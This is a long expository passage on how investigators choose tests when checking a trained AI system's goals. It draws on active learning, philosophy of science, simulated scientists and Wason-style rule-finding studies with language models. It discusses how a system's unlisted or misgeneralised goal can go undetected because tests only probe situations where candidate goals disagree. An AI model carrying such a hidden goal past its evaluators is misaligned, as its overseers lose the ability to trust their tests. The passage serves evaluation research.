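Both mice in the previous section give themselves away only if somebody opens the exit, and the rule provides no reason to. Write a test situation as $(x, z)$, where $z$ is a factor that doesn't affect any candidate's prediction. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x, z) = \mathrm{EIG}(x, z') \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

because expected information gain depends on nothing but the predictions. In the disagreement region, the investigator therefore runs some version of the test but has no preference about which.

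In practice, the investigator probably runs the default version of each test. If the exit is shut when the test environment starts, it stays shut. If opening it takes any effort, an investigator who wants the most information per hour will prefer to leave it shut. With ten ignored factors that each have two settings, every disagreement test has 1,024 equally valuable versions, and the investigator may see only one of them.

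This neglect is milder than the neglect of the agreement region because it's easier to correct. Flipping a coin to decide whether the exit is open loses no information, and in three disagreement tests the exit would be open at least once with probability 7/8. Choosing by coin flip among equally valuable tests would never have put the cheese in the corner, because tests with the cheese there were less valuable than the others. Some test environments also vary ignored factors by accident. For example, the program that generates mazes for Abdel Sadek and colleagues can wall the cheese off from the mouse, but it can't vary a factor that its programmers left out, such as an exit.

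Designers leave such factors out of rewards for much the same reason. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Alice writes a reward that gets her robot to a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths. She hasn't considered lava, and the robot later drives into it. The paper proposes that a robot that knows which settings its designer had in mind should treat her reward as evidence about those settings only. If none of them contained lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that penalizes it fit that evidence equally well, so the robot should stay uncertain between them. An investigator could likewise treat test results as no evidence about any factor that stayed at its default.

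This attitude is hard to keep up when the candidates don't allow for it. Mindermann and colleagues gave simulated designers rewards that depended on combinations of features, while the algorithm assumed that each feature contributed separately. The algorithm became quite certain about the reward and then did badly in new environments. Our mouse's goal also depends on a combination of features, since the cheese being near the exit and the exit being open matter only together.

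### What agreement among candidates is worth

Anyone can invent an unlisted goal that a given set of tests would miss, by making it differ from the listed goals only in untested situations. That alone isn't much of a reason to worry. The philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar complaint about arguments that evidence can't settle which theory to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he thought such arguments wrongly treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. The investigator needs to know how likely it is that the list omits a plausible goal that differs from the listed ones only where they agree.

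The same entry traces the worry about missing hypotheses to John Stuart Mill, who suspected that besides two rival hypotheses there were "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but that our experience doesn't equip us to imagine. The physicist Pierre Duhem applied this worry to crucial experiments, which are disagreement tests between two theories. The standard example in his day was whether light is a stream of particles or a wave. Refuting one theory proves the other only if there is no third possibility, and Duhem saw no way to rule out a third in physics.

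More recently, the philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists often accept a theory after eliminating every alternative they can think of, and that later scientists then take seriously a theory that had never occurred to them. According to Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, Stanford's condition for reliable inference by elimination amounts to having considered all the plausible alternatives. He accepts that people usually meet this condition in everyday life. An investigator can probably meet it for a small maze too, by listing the walls, exits and objects and asking whether each might matter. This would be much harder for a system that can encounter almost anything.

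If several candidate goals agree about an untested situation, the value of that agreement depends on where the candidates came from. Suppose there's a 10% chance that an open exit matters to the mouse when the cheese is in the corner. Five people each write a candidate goal. If exits do matter, each person has an even chance of noticing this, and anyone who notices writes a candidate that predicts something other than the corner. All five candidates predict the corner.

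If the five people worked independently, they would all overlook exits with probability 1/32, so their agreement would reduce the chance that the exit matters from 10% to about 0.3%. But if they all worked from the same list of features, they would all overlook exits whenever the list omitted them, which would happen half the time. Their agreement would then reduce the chance only to about 5%, the same as one person's candidate would.

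Most real groups are somewhere in between. If there is a one in five chance that all five people relied on the same list, and they otherwise worked independently, the result is about 1.4%. Adding more people who agree hardly helps, because the possibility of a shared list keeps the figure above 1.1%. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued for similar reasons that science is more objective when its participants bring different assumptions. But even people who have never met may not be independent here, because they would all be fitting their candidates to the same training record, in which the exit was always shut.

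Most unlisted goals would probably show up in ordinary tests, for two reasons. First, a missing factor isn't enough to hide a goal, since a mouse that left through any open exit would also do so with the cheese elsewhere. For the mouse to deviate from the predictions only in the agreement region, its goal must combine the missing factor with the feature that separates the candidates, which in this maze is the location of the cheese. Second, the agreement region in this maze consists of situations that closely resemble training, where trained behavior seems most likely to carry over.

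Real systems often depart from expectations in ways that are easy to see. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. It's hard to imagine anyone listing that as a candidate goal beforehand, yet it showed up in the obvious test for distinguishing a goal of collecting keys from a goal of opening chests.

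Still, networks learn goals that depend on where things are. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese helped predict whether their network would go there, even after they accounted for the number of steps to reach it. They found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions. They also replaced some of the original network's internal signals in one maze with signals from other mazes, so that it behaved as if the cheese had moved. It went to the apparent cheese when that was near where the cheese had been during training, but not when it was far away. If a network like this also learned something about exits, its response to an open exit could plausibly depend on how near the cheese was.

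## Does keeping every surviving candidate in play solve the problem?

Researchers in *active learning*, where a program decides which examples a person should label, have found a similar kind of neglect and a provable fix for it. The fix carries over to goals if test situations are treated as the examples, the system's behavior as the labels, and candidate goals as the program's hypotheses. Its guarantee is probably the best reason to think that disagreement-driven selection is safe, so the details matter.

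### Four groups on a line

An example from Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows the neglect most clearly. Points lie in four groups along a line, and each point has the label + or −. The program can only use rules that label everything to the left of a single boundary − and everything to the right +.

| Group, from the left | Share of points | True labels | Rule the program settles on | Best available rule |
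|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | − | − | − |
| Second | 5% | + | − (all wrong) | + |
| Third | 5% | Left half −, right half + | Left half −, right half + | + (half wrong) |
| Fourth | 45% | + | + | + |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

Like many practical methods, the program gets labels for a few random points, fits a boundary, and then repeatedly queries the label of the unlabeled point closest to its current boundary. If it starts with ten random points, they all come from the two large groups about 35% of the time. When this happens in Dasgupta's example, the first boundary falls inside the third group, and so does every later query. The program ends up with a boundary in the middle of that group and an error of 5%, although a boundary to the left of the second group would have an error of 2.5%. More labels don't help, because none of them come from the second group.

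### Asking wherever two survivors disagree

The program goes wrong because it uses only its single best rule to decide where to look. In the early 1990s, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed keeping every rule that fits the labels so far. The program receives points one at a time. If all the surviving rules give a point the same label, the program assigns that label without requesting the true one. If any two disagree, it requests the true label and discards the rules that were wrong.

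After a few labels from the two large groups, the survivors include every boundary between those groups. They disagree about both small groups, so the program will ask about the second group if a point from it comes up. This method, which Dasgupta calls "mellow", asks about any point that is at all informative rather than picking the most informative one.

If one of the rules is perfect, it always survives, so every filled-in label is correct. In the four-group example, no rule is perfect, and the outcome depends on chance. If the program gets a label from the second group first, it discards every boundary to the right of that point and eventually finds the best rule. But if it first gets a − from the third group, it discards every boundary to the left of that point, including the best one, and never requests a label from the second group. Points in the second group are twice as common as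 − points in the third, so the program discards the best rule one time in three.

In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, solved this by not discarding a rule over a single mistake. Their program handles each new point as follows:

1. It finds the best rule that labels the point + and the best rule that labels it −. Both rules must agree with every label it has filled in before, and the best rule is the one with the fewest mistakes on the labels it has asked for.
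2. If one of the two makes so many more mistakes that chance is an unlikely explanation, the program fills in the other rule's label without asking. It does the same if no remaining rule gives the point one of the labels.
3. Otherwise, it asks.

Some of the filled-in labels will be wrong, but this doesn't affect which rule wins. Suppose the program has seen $n$ points and filled in $k$ labels wrongly. Every surviving rule agrees with every filled-in label, so every survivor makes those same $k$ mistakes. If rule $h$ makes another $a_h$ mistakes on the points the program asked about, its true error on the sample and the error the program computes are

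$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{true}}(h) = \frac{a_h + k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{err}_{\text{computed}}(h) = \frac{a_h}{n}$$

The $k$ cancels when the program compares two survivors, so it ranks them correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the program never discards the best rule in the class, and that the rule it finally chooses has an error of at most $\nu$, the best rule's error, plus a term that shrinks as more points arrive. In the four-group example, the program's error would approach 2.5%.

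The 2007 method is an improvement for goals too. For example, the mouse carries cheese out of the maze only when the cheese is near an open exit, and the candidates are "go to the cheese" and "leave if the exit is open, otherwise go to the cheese". The investigator records only whether the mouse leaves, and all four test situations are equally common. The first candidate is wrong when the cheese is in the corner and the exit is open, and the second is wrong when the cheese is elsewhere and the exit is open. Under the Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method, the first of these two situations to come up eliminates one candidate, and the investigator never tests the other situation. Under the 2007 method, both candidates are wrong a quarter of the time, so neither falls far enough behind to be dropped. The investigator keeps testing both situations and can see that neither candidate is right.

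### The least wrong candidate on the list

That only works because one of the candidates mentions the exit. If we go back to the list with just "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and record whether the mouse ends up in the corner, both candidates predict the corner whenever the cheese is there and the exit is open. The program therefore always fills in "corner" for these situations without asking. It then reports that "go to the cheese" has made no mistakes, although the mouse takes the cheese out of the maze in a quarter of all situations. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires an error close to that of the best candidate on the list, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

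Errors in the filled-in behavior count equally against every surviving candidate, so they don't affect the ranking, but they make it impossible to tell how wrong the winner is. Suppose the program has seen 1,000 test situations and filled in 900 of them. On the other 100, candidate A made 3 mistakes and candidate B made 20. If all the filled-in behavior is right, the true errors are 0.3% and 2%. If all of it is wrong, they are 90.3% and 92%. The program has the same records in both cases and ranks A first. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that without the missing labels they can't reliably compute true errors, only differences between rules that agree on those labels. They also call the filled-in labels "completely reliable", more so than the ones a person supplied, but they mean reliable as a guide to what the best rule predicts, not necessarily true.

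In the four-group example, a rule with three boundaries could label every point correctly, but it isn't among the hypotheses the program can consider. Once the program settles on the best single boundary, it labels the whole third group + and no longer counts the − points there as mistakes.

Dasgupta's *Recent advances in active learning* describes a form of another standard repair that has the same limit. The program asks about each point with some probability $p$ and counts each answer it gets $1/p$ times. A point with a one in ten chance of being selected therefore counts ten times if selected, so the total error is right on average. But this requires every $p$ to be above zero, and Dasgupta's suggested rule sets $p$ in proportion to how much the surviving candidates differ. Where they all agree, $p$ is zero, so the program never asks and those points never enter the total. The survivors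 are again ranked correctly, but the total doesn't measure how wrong they are.

These methods fix neglect caused by consulting too few of the available hypotheses. Suppose a fifth of the surviving boundaries would label the second group +. A committee of three boundaries, drawn at random from the survivors, would unanimously label the group − about half the time and ignore it. For a committee of ten, this falls to about 11%, and a program that consults every survivor can't miss the group. But if no hypothesis in the class labels the group +, even the largest committee will unanimously label it −. An investigator with a short list of goals can easily consult all of them, so the 2007 method helps mainly by not dropping imperfect goals too early.

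### What a broader list costs

An investigator could start with a class of hypotheses broad enough to include the truth, but would then lose much of what makes active learning attractive. When a single boundary is the right rule, finding it to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels. Binary search needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so 20 labels can do the work of a million. More generally, when some hypothesis is perfect, the Cohn-Atlas-Ladner method needs roughly $\theta d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ for random labeling. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is, and $\theta$ is the *disagreement coefficient*:

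$$\theta = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}$$

The set $B(h^*, r)$ contains the hypotheses that differ from the best one, $h^*$, on at most a share $r$ of the points. When each hypothesis is a single boundary, these all lie within $r$ of the best boundary on either side. Together they disagree about a share $2r$ of the points, so $\theta = 2$.

Now suppose each hypothesis labels one interval + and everything else −, and the true interval contains a small share $p$ of the points. Many other small intervals differ from the true one on only slightly more than $p$ of the points, but they can be anywhere on the line. For every point, at least two of these hypotheses disagree about the label, so $\theta$ is at least $1/p$. Dasgupta and colleagues found in simulations that the program at first requested every label, for a period roughly proportional to $1/p$, and became efficient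 only afterwards.

A goal with a rare exception has much the same structure. If the investigator lists "go to the cheese" along with every version of it that has an exception in some small set of situations, the agreement region is empty, so it can't contain the exception. But the investigator then has to test every situation that comes up until the exception appears, which is no better than testing at random. Melo and Lopes reached a similar conclusion about a list with a reward for every possible policy.

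Savings also shrink when the best hypothesis has a high error rate. The number of labels the 2007 method needs includes a term of order $\theta d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, and for some data no active method can avoid the $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ part. The corresponding term for random labeling is $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$. If the best candidate is wrong a quarter of the time and the investigator wants an error rate very close to that, choosing which tests to run can at best reduce their number to about a quarter of what random labeling needs, ignoring constants.

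Later work has improved these methods but kept their aim. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs at most about $\log |H|$ times as many queries as the best possible algorithm for a class of $|H|$ hypotheses. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), exponential savings in queries typically appear only for relatively simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and with favorable noise.

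### Missed clusters and missed classes

Text classification shows why people often don't use the repair. So many linear rules over thousands of word frequencies can fit a few hundred labels that the surviving rules disagree about almost every unread document. Practitioners therefore tend to fit one model and ask for labels on the documents it classifies with the least certainty, which is the method that fails on the four groups.

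Active learning failed on real documents too. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, studied programs that learn to pick out documents relevant to a category. After 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters the program had missed, a problem they named the *missed cluster effect*. They also reported evidence that no general and efficient method can both correct this bias and identify which categories a program has learned.

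A year later, the same researchers tried a partial remedy in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). They started each of 43 categories with five relevant and five irrelevant stories and ran 200 rounds. Without the remedy, the program found 54% of the relevant stories in one category, compared with 77% for a program trained on all the labels. Yet 83% of the stories it picked out were relevant, so anyone who checked only those would have thought it was doing well. For the remedy, they restricted queries after round 50 to stories containing words that were common in the labeled set. This raised the share found in that category to about 69%. Across all the categories, the average relative gain was only 5.1%, and the smallest categories didn't benefit.

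Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, studied a more extreme case, the *missed class effect*, in which the program overlooks an entire class. They built a corpus of about 344,000 words and other tokens in which terms for cancers were roughly nine times as common as people's names, and the two never shared a sentence. The program had to recognize both, but started from 20 sentences that contained neither. It ignored people's names for over 4,000 tokens when it chose individual tokens to ask about, and for almost 30,000 when it chose whole sentences. During that time it became reasonably good at recognizing cancer terms, but was confidently wrong about the names.

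This case is closer to an unlisted goal than the four groups are, because the program's training data had no examples of the missing class. The program recovered by accident. It sometimes misclassified a name as a possible cancer term and requested a human label, which could be the missing class. After a few such labels, it learned the class quickly.

In a biomedical corpus, Tomanek and colleagues found that choosing whole sentences to label largely prevented the problem. About a quarter of the sentences that mentioned the common class also mentioned the rare one, so the program got labels for both when it asked about the common class. Choosing single tokens from the same corpus still delayed learning of the rare class. This is another reason to record more from a test than the outcome the candidates disagree about.

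Newer language models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Mind the User!* (Romberg, 2023) compared five ways of choosing examples for BERT, a pretrained language model, on six datasets. Each run began with labels for 50 random examples and added 50 more in each of 20 rounds. On average, choosing examples the model was uncertain about found more of the classes than choosing at random. But on a set of questions with 46 types of answer, one uncertainty method repeatedly failed to find every type within 20 rounds, and in the worst case it needed 60. Random choice also failed there, apparently because some types were extremely rare. When Romberg required every type to have at least 20 examples, random choice found them all in time, but the uncertainty method still didn't. Within those 20 rounds on the original questions, the uncertainty method's overall accuracy score had reached that of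 a model trained on all the labels, so the score didn't show that some types were missing.

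## Has this neglect been observed in experiments?

Blind spots like those of the text-labeling programs also appear when a simulated scientist, a person or a language model chooses what to test. In these experiments, the simulated scientists try to describe an artificial world, and the people and language models try to guess a hidden rule. None of the experiments tests the goals of a trained system, but they do show how an investigator's way of choosing tests affects what they find out, which would presumably matter when investigating goals too.

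### Simulated scientists

In a 2022 preprint, *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists to compare ways of choosing the next experiment. Each simulated world is a set of points in several dimensions, grouped into several clusters. Each point could represent an alien, and the dimensions could be measurable properties of its species, such as height, weight, brain size and score on a memory test. To run an experiment, a scientist fixes the value of one dimension, say brain size, and observes an alien drawn at random from those with that value.

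A scientist's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then reconstructs the observation from them. A larger reconstruction error means a worse theory. The scientists update their theories after every observation and share observations or theories with the rest of their group.

Most of the strategies come from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper recommended experiments that are likely to refute a theory, Imre Lakatos stressed crucial experiments that decide between two theories, and Thomas Kuhn thought scientists mostly run experiments whose results they already expect. The table compares each strategy's average error with that of random choice, so a negative number means less error than random choice.

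| Strategy | Where the scientist looks next | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Near an earlier observation that the theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Falsification | Near an earlier observation that the theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | Near an earlier observation on which two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
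| Disagreement and confirmation | Near an earlier observation that meets both conditions | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Near an earlier observation that meets both conditions | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | Far from all earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |

These estimates come from 9,060 simulations and control for factors such as group size and the complexity of the world. The final version of the paper, published in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026, has the same figures for this experiment.

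All five strategies guided by theories led to theories that fit the group's own data better than random choice did, but fit the world worse. Confirmation had the lowest error on the group's data and the highest error on the world. The scientists couldn't notice this, because they could only check their theories against data that they or their colleagues had collected. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova attributes this to the narrower range of data these strategies collect, which makes them less likely to turn up observations that would challenge a theory.

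Dubova and colleagues found that the result isn't explained by overfitting, in which a theory matches its own data too closely and does badly on anything new. Across individual simulations, groups with less error on their own data tended to have less error on the world too (a rank correlation of 0.35). The two measures conflict only when comparing strategies. A better fit is therefore some evidence of a better theory if two groups chose their experiments in the same way, but it can mislead if they didn't. Similarly, an investigator shouldn't give a clean record from disagreement tests the same credit as one from tests chosen at random.

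Even the scientists who followed a strategy other than random choice made their first ten observations at random, and 10% of their choices after that. They still ended up with worse theories, which is slightly discouraging for an investigator who hopes to fix the problem by adding a few random tests. But the scientists needed enough data to describe a whole world, whereas one mouse walking out of the maze with the cheese is enough to show that a list of goals is incomplete.

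Dubova and colleagues also tried giving the scientists less time or starting them with good theories, but neither change made the theory-guided strategies better than random choice. In a comment on a blog post about the preprint, Dubova wrote that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to perform best, but couldn't find a setting in which they did.

The simulated disagreement strategy differs somewhat from the disagreement-driven selection in the earlier sections, because it looks for each new observation near an old one. Some of the narrowness may therefore come from staying near old observations and not from seeking disagreement. An investigator with a list of candidate goals can choose any situation where those goals predict different behavior, however unfamiliar. But the simulated scientists had an advantage over such an investigator, because they revised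 their theories after every observation and weren't restricted to a fixed list.

### What random choice takes for granted

The simulation's measure of success also favors random choice. Dubova and colleagues score theories on representative samples of the world, and random choice collects representative samples. Novelty-seeking scientists scored worse because their data was varied but unrepresentative. An investigator looking for an unlisted goal cares less about being right on average than about finding the one kind of situation where the system departs from what the listed goals predict. Unrepresentative data may be fine for that purpose, and the simulation doesn't settle whether random choice or novelty would be better.

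A more basic objection is that experimenters can't sample at random from a space that nobody has defined. Jessica makes this point in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, the blog post on which Dubova commented, using an example from her own field, the study of how people read graphs. Someone who wanted to choose a graph-reading experiment at random would first have to decide which graph types, tasks and datasets to choose from, and that decision already involves a theory about what matters. Dubova and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had built the world themselves and knew all its dimensions.

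Placing the cheese at random in the maze doesn't open the exit. The investigator also has to vary whether the exit is open, which requires noticing that the maze has an exit. This is easier than listing the right goal, because an investigator can notice the exit without guessing that the mouse wants to carry cheese through it.

Jessica doubts that researchers who chose conditions more or less at random, without defining the space, could tell their random choices from their hunches. People are poor at producing random sequences, for instance, because they avoid repetition. As a compromise, she prefers that researchers state the range of conditions a claim is meant to cover and then sample from it more representatively. Her example is research on overconfidence, which has used questions such as whether Rome or New York is further south. Most people get this wrong because Rome is warmer. Drawing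 questions from all pairs of large cities would probably give a fairer measure of overconfidence.

A random test is also less likely to find the revealing situation when that situation depends on many dimensions. If ten two-way settings must all be right, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Dubova and colleagues' results do little to address this problem, even though random choice still came out ahead when they varied the number of dimensions. Their scientists set one dimension at a time, and the world supplied the others, mostly in common combinations. Those combinations also counted most in the final score, so a theory that was badly wrong about one rare combination would have scored only slightly lower.

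Some commenters on Jessica's post were skeptical for other reasons. One argued that science aims at useful accuracy, and that a simple, powerful theory may be worth more than a better average fit. Another pointed out that some radio signals look like noise to anyone who doesn't know how the transmitter changes frequency, so a researcher without a theory might not recognize a result. The second objection has some force when studying goals, since an investigator can mistake behavior that reveals a goal for a slip.

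One commenter, Sandro, described a real dispute that resembles the simulation. About 20 years earlier, economists disagreed about whether people in experiments play Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best reply to the others'. The prediction did well in experiments run by believers and badly in those run by doubters, because there are an immense number of possible games and each camp picked the kind that suited it. Sandro said this was why some researchers proposed testing the prediction on randomly selected games. This is one person's recollection, not a study, but it's a case where random selection from a defined set addressed a problem that more experiments of the usual kind would have prolonged.

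### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase.

Suppose an investigator gives equal weight to three candidate rules: "even numbers rising by two", "rising by two" and "rising by equal steps". The true rule is not on the list.

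| Numbers | "Even numbers rising by two" | "Rising by two" | "Rising by equal steps" | True answer | Value before any tests (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 3-5-7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| 3-6-9 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| 1-2-9 | No | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The investigator tries 3-5-7, and the "yes" eliminates "even numbers rising by two". Testing 3-6-9 is now expected to give one full bit of information, and another "yes" eliminates "rising by two". If the investigator had tried 3-6-9 first, that one answer would have eliminated both rules. Only "rising by equal steps" is left, so every further test is expected to give zero bits, and the investigator stops. The investigator never tries 1-2-9, which fits the true rule but none of the three candidates.

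More disagreement tests wouldn't have helped. Each candidate is a special case of the next, and the last is a special case of the true rule. When the candidates disagree about some numbers, at least one accepts them, so the true rule does too and the answer is always "yes". The true rule differs from "equal steps" only on numbers that rise by unequal steps, which every candidate rejects. This is the condition $D \subseteq \mathrm{AGR}(V)$ from the maze. It arises naturally here, since the true rule, "any rising numbers", is simpler than any of the candidates.

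The candidates agree that 1-2-9 would get a "no", but the investigator has not tested this agreement, which hides the rule. When the investigator stops, all three answers on record, counting the original 2-4-6, are "yes".

There are 8,000 ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 20. The candidates make different predictions for only 82 of them, and testing any one of 1,050 would show that "equal steps" is wrong. A random choice would therefore reveal the mistake about 13% of the time, while disagreement-driven selection never would.

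### What people did

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) recounts Wason's results. His 29 participants wrote down their reason for each test and could announce a rule at any time within 45 minutes. Only six were right the first time, although 21 eventually found the rule. Those six proposed numbers that contradicted their current hypothesis an average of 1.79 times for every time they proposed numbers that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

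The later successes depended on Wason telling people when the rule they had announced was wrong, so that they could look for another. Nobody tells an investigator who settles on "go to the cheese" that this is the wrong goal, so the first announcement is the better comparison. 23 of the 29 people announced a wrong rule first.

The investigator with the three candidates goes wrong without showing *confirmation bias*, the preference for tests that fit one's hypothesis. Suppose the first guess is "even numbers rising by two", which the first test, 3-5-7, contradicts. The next guess is "rising by two", which 3-6-9 contradicts. On Wason's measure, that is two contradicting tests and no fitting ones, a better record than his successful participants had, yet the investigator ends up with the wrong rule. Trying to refute each hypothesis in turn is not enough if each test fits another hypothesis on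 the list.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha corrected Wason's interpretation in 1987. They distinguished a positive test, which the current hypothesis says will fit the rule, from a negative test, which it says won't. A positive test is not necessarily an attempt to avoid bad news. If the hypothesis is "rising by equal steps" and the true rule is "even numbers rising by two", then 3-6-9 is a positive test and gets a "no", which refutes the hypothesis. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out all the cases:

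| Hypothesis compared with the true rule | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | Negative only |
| Too broad | Positive only |
| Partly overlapping | Either |
| No overlap | Either |
| Identical | None |

Wason's task belongs in the first row because 2-4-6 suggests rules that are too narrow. Even there, a negative test exposes a wrong guess only if the true rule accepts the numbers tested. For example, 6-4-2 is a negative test of "numbers rising in equal steps", but it gets the "no" that this guess predicts.

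This correction helps less with the mouse. If the rule is the set of situations in which the mouse leaves the maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both imply that the set is empty, so every test of this hypothesis is a negative one. Advice to run negative tests therefore gives the investigator no particular reason to open the exit or put the cheese next to it.

### Language models as rule finders

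Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of them both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, making 11 configurations in total. Each game started with three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "in decreasing order". The model then alternated between guessing the rule and proposing new numbers for 45 rounds. It was told whether the numbers fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guess was right.

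Each configuration played 80 games. Without further instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. This was a generous measure, since a model succeeded if it stated the right rule at any point, even if it later dropped that rule. Every configuration preferred tests that fitted its current guess. Qwen3-32B with thinking proposed numbers that contradicted its guess in only about one test in eight, and even Gemini-2.5-Pro did so only about 40% of the time. GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all with its first guess, so its tests never led it from a wrong guess to the right rule.

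The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of an earlier example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Somebody who noticed that 2-4-6 has equal steps would try unequal ones, perhaps 1-2-9. *Dual-Goal* labels numbers DAX if they fit the rule and MED if they don't, and tells the model to find the rule for each label. In the worked example, an investigator who had to describe MED would have no examples of it and would need to look for some, most naturally among the numbers that every candidate rejects.

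| Success rate | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six configurations with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five configurations without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% |

The paper's headline result, a rise in average success from 42% to 56%, matches only the configurations with thinking. Without thinking, Dual-Goal made the models worse, perhaps because tracking two rules was too much for them. With thinking, both instructions also led to more contradicting tests. For Qwen3-32B, their share rose from about 12% to 35% with Think-in-Opposites and 44% with Dual-Goal.

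Configurations that ran more contradicting tests generally solved more games. But turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it ran a much smaller share of contradicting tests. Better reasoning about the answers can apparently make up for worse tests to some extent.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the habit permanent. They trained Qwen3-8B on tests that the larger Qwen3-32B had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate without any special instruction rose from 21% to 59%. Training Qwen3-32B on its own Think-in-Opposites tests raised its success rate from 41% to 64%. They then gave the trained models a different puzzle, in which the player places objects on a machine to work out which of them switch it on and in what combination. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B's improvement, from 32% to 38%, could easily be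 chance.

### Hypotheses that are too narrow

The starting numbers in that study fitted both narrow and broad rules, so a model's first guess could be too narrow or too broad. Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted the first guess to usually be too narrow, so they replaced the numbers with words and took the hidden rules from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories. In one game, the hidden rule is "animals" but the three starting examples are all vertebrates. A player who guesses "vertebrates" can keep proposing animals like dogs, eagles and sharks and will always be told that they fit. The player can only discover that the rule is broader by proposing something outside the guess, such as three insects.

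Twelve language models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. Like Wason's participants, they were told when a guess was wrong. Success ranged from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models not trained to reason at length.

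The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. It estimates that a typical language model has about an 88% chance of success with only negative tests and about 10% with only positive ones. The same pattern appeared within a single model, GPT-5.2-Chat, whose tests were 20% positive in the games it won and 50% positive in those it lost. Some of this correlation may arise because models that are stuck fall back on positive tests, but the experiment's design gives good reason to expect that relying on positive tests also reduces success. In nearly all the models, the current guess was too narrow in more than half the tests, and a positive test can't refute a guess that is too narrow.

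Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that positive tests would usually fail, so their results show how much this way of testing lowers success rates when a hypothesis is too narrow, but not how often hypotheses about real systems are too narrow. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the success rates may be out of date. In the main experiments of both studies, the models stated one hypothesis at a time, so the results are direct evidence about the habit of testing cases where one's favorite hypothesis predicts "yes", but only indirect evidence about an investigator who deliberately compares several hypotheses.

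Running the right test didn't guarantee success either. When the stronger models lost, they often moved from a guess that was too narrow to one that only partly overlapped with the true rule. In 23 of the 25 games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as which letter they started with. An investigator who sees the mouse carry the cheese out of the maze could make a similar mistake by adding a new candidate goal that fits this behavior but is still wrong.

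The hardest hidden rule was "artifacts", which most of the models found in no more than 30% of games, while GPT-5.2-Chat won every game in which the rule was "animals". Artifacts have little in common except that people made them. A player who discovers that "musical instruments" is too narrow still has to think of a category that also includes churches and missiles.

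## Can the rule for choosing tests be changed so that agreement no longer counts as worthless?

The people and language models in those experiments chose tests by habit, and a better habit often helped. An investigator who calculates the value of each test can instead change the formula. Expected information gain can mislead when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true, a problem called misspecification, so statisticians have proposed several replacements for it. The question here is how much value each replacement gives to a test on which all the candidates agree.

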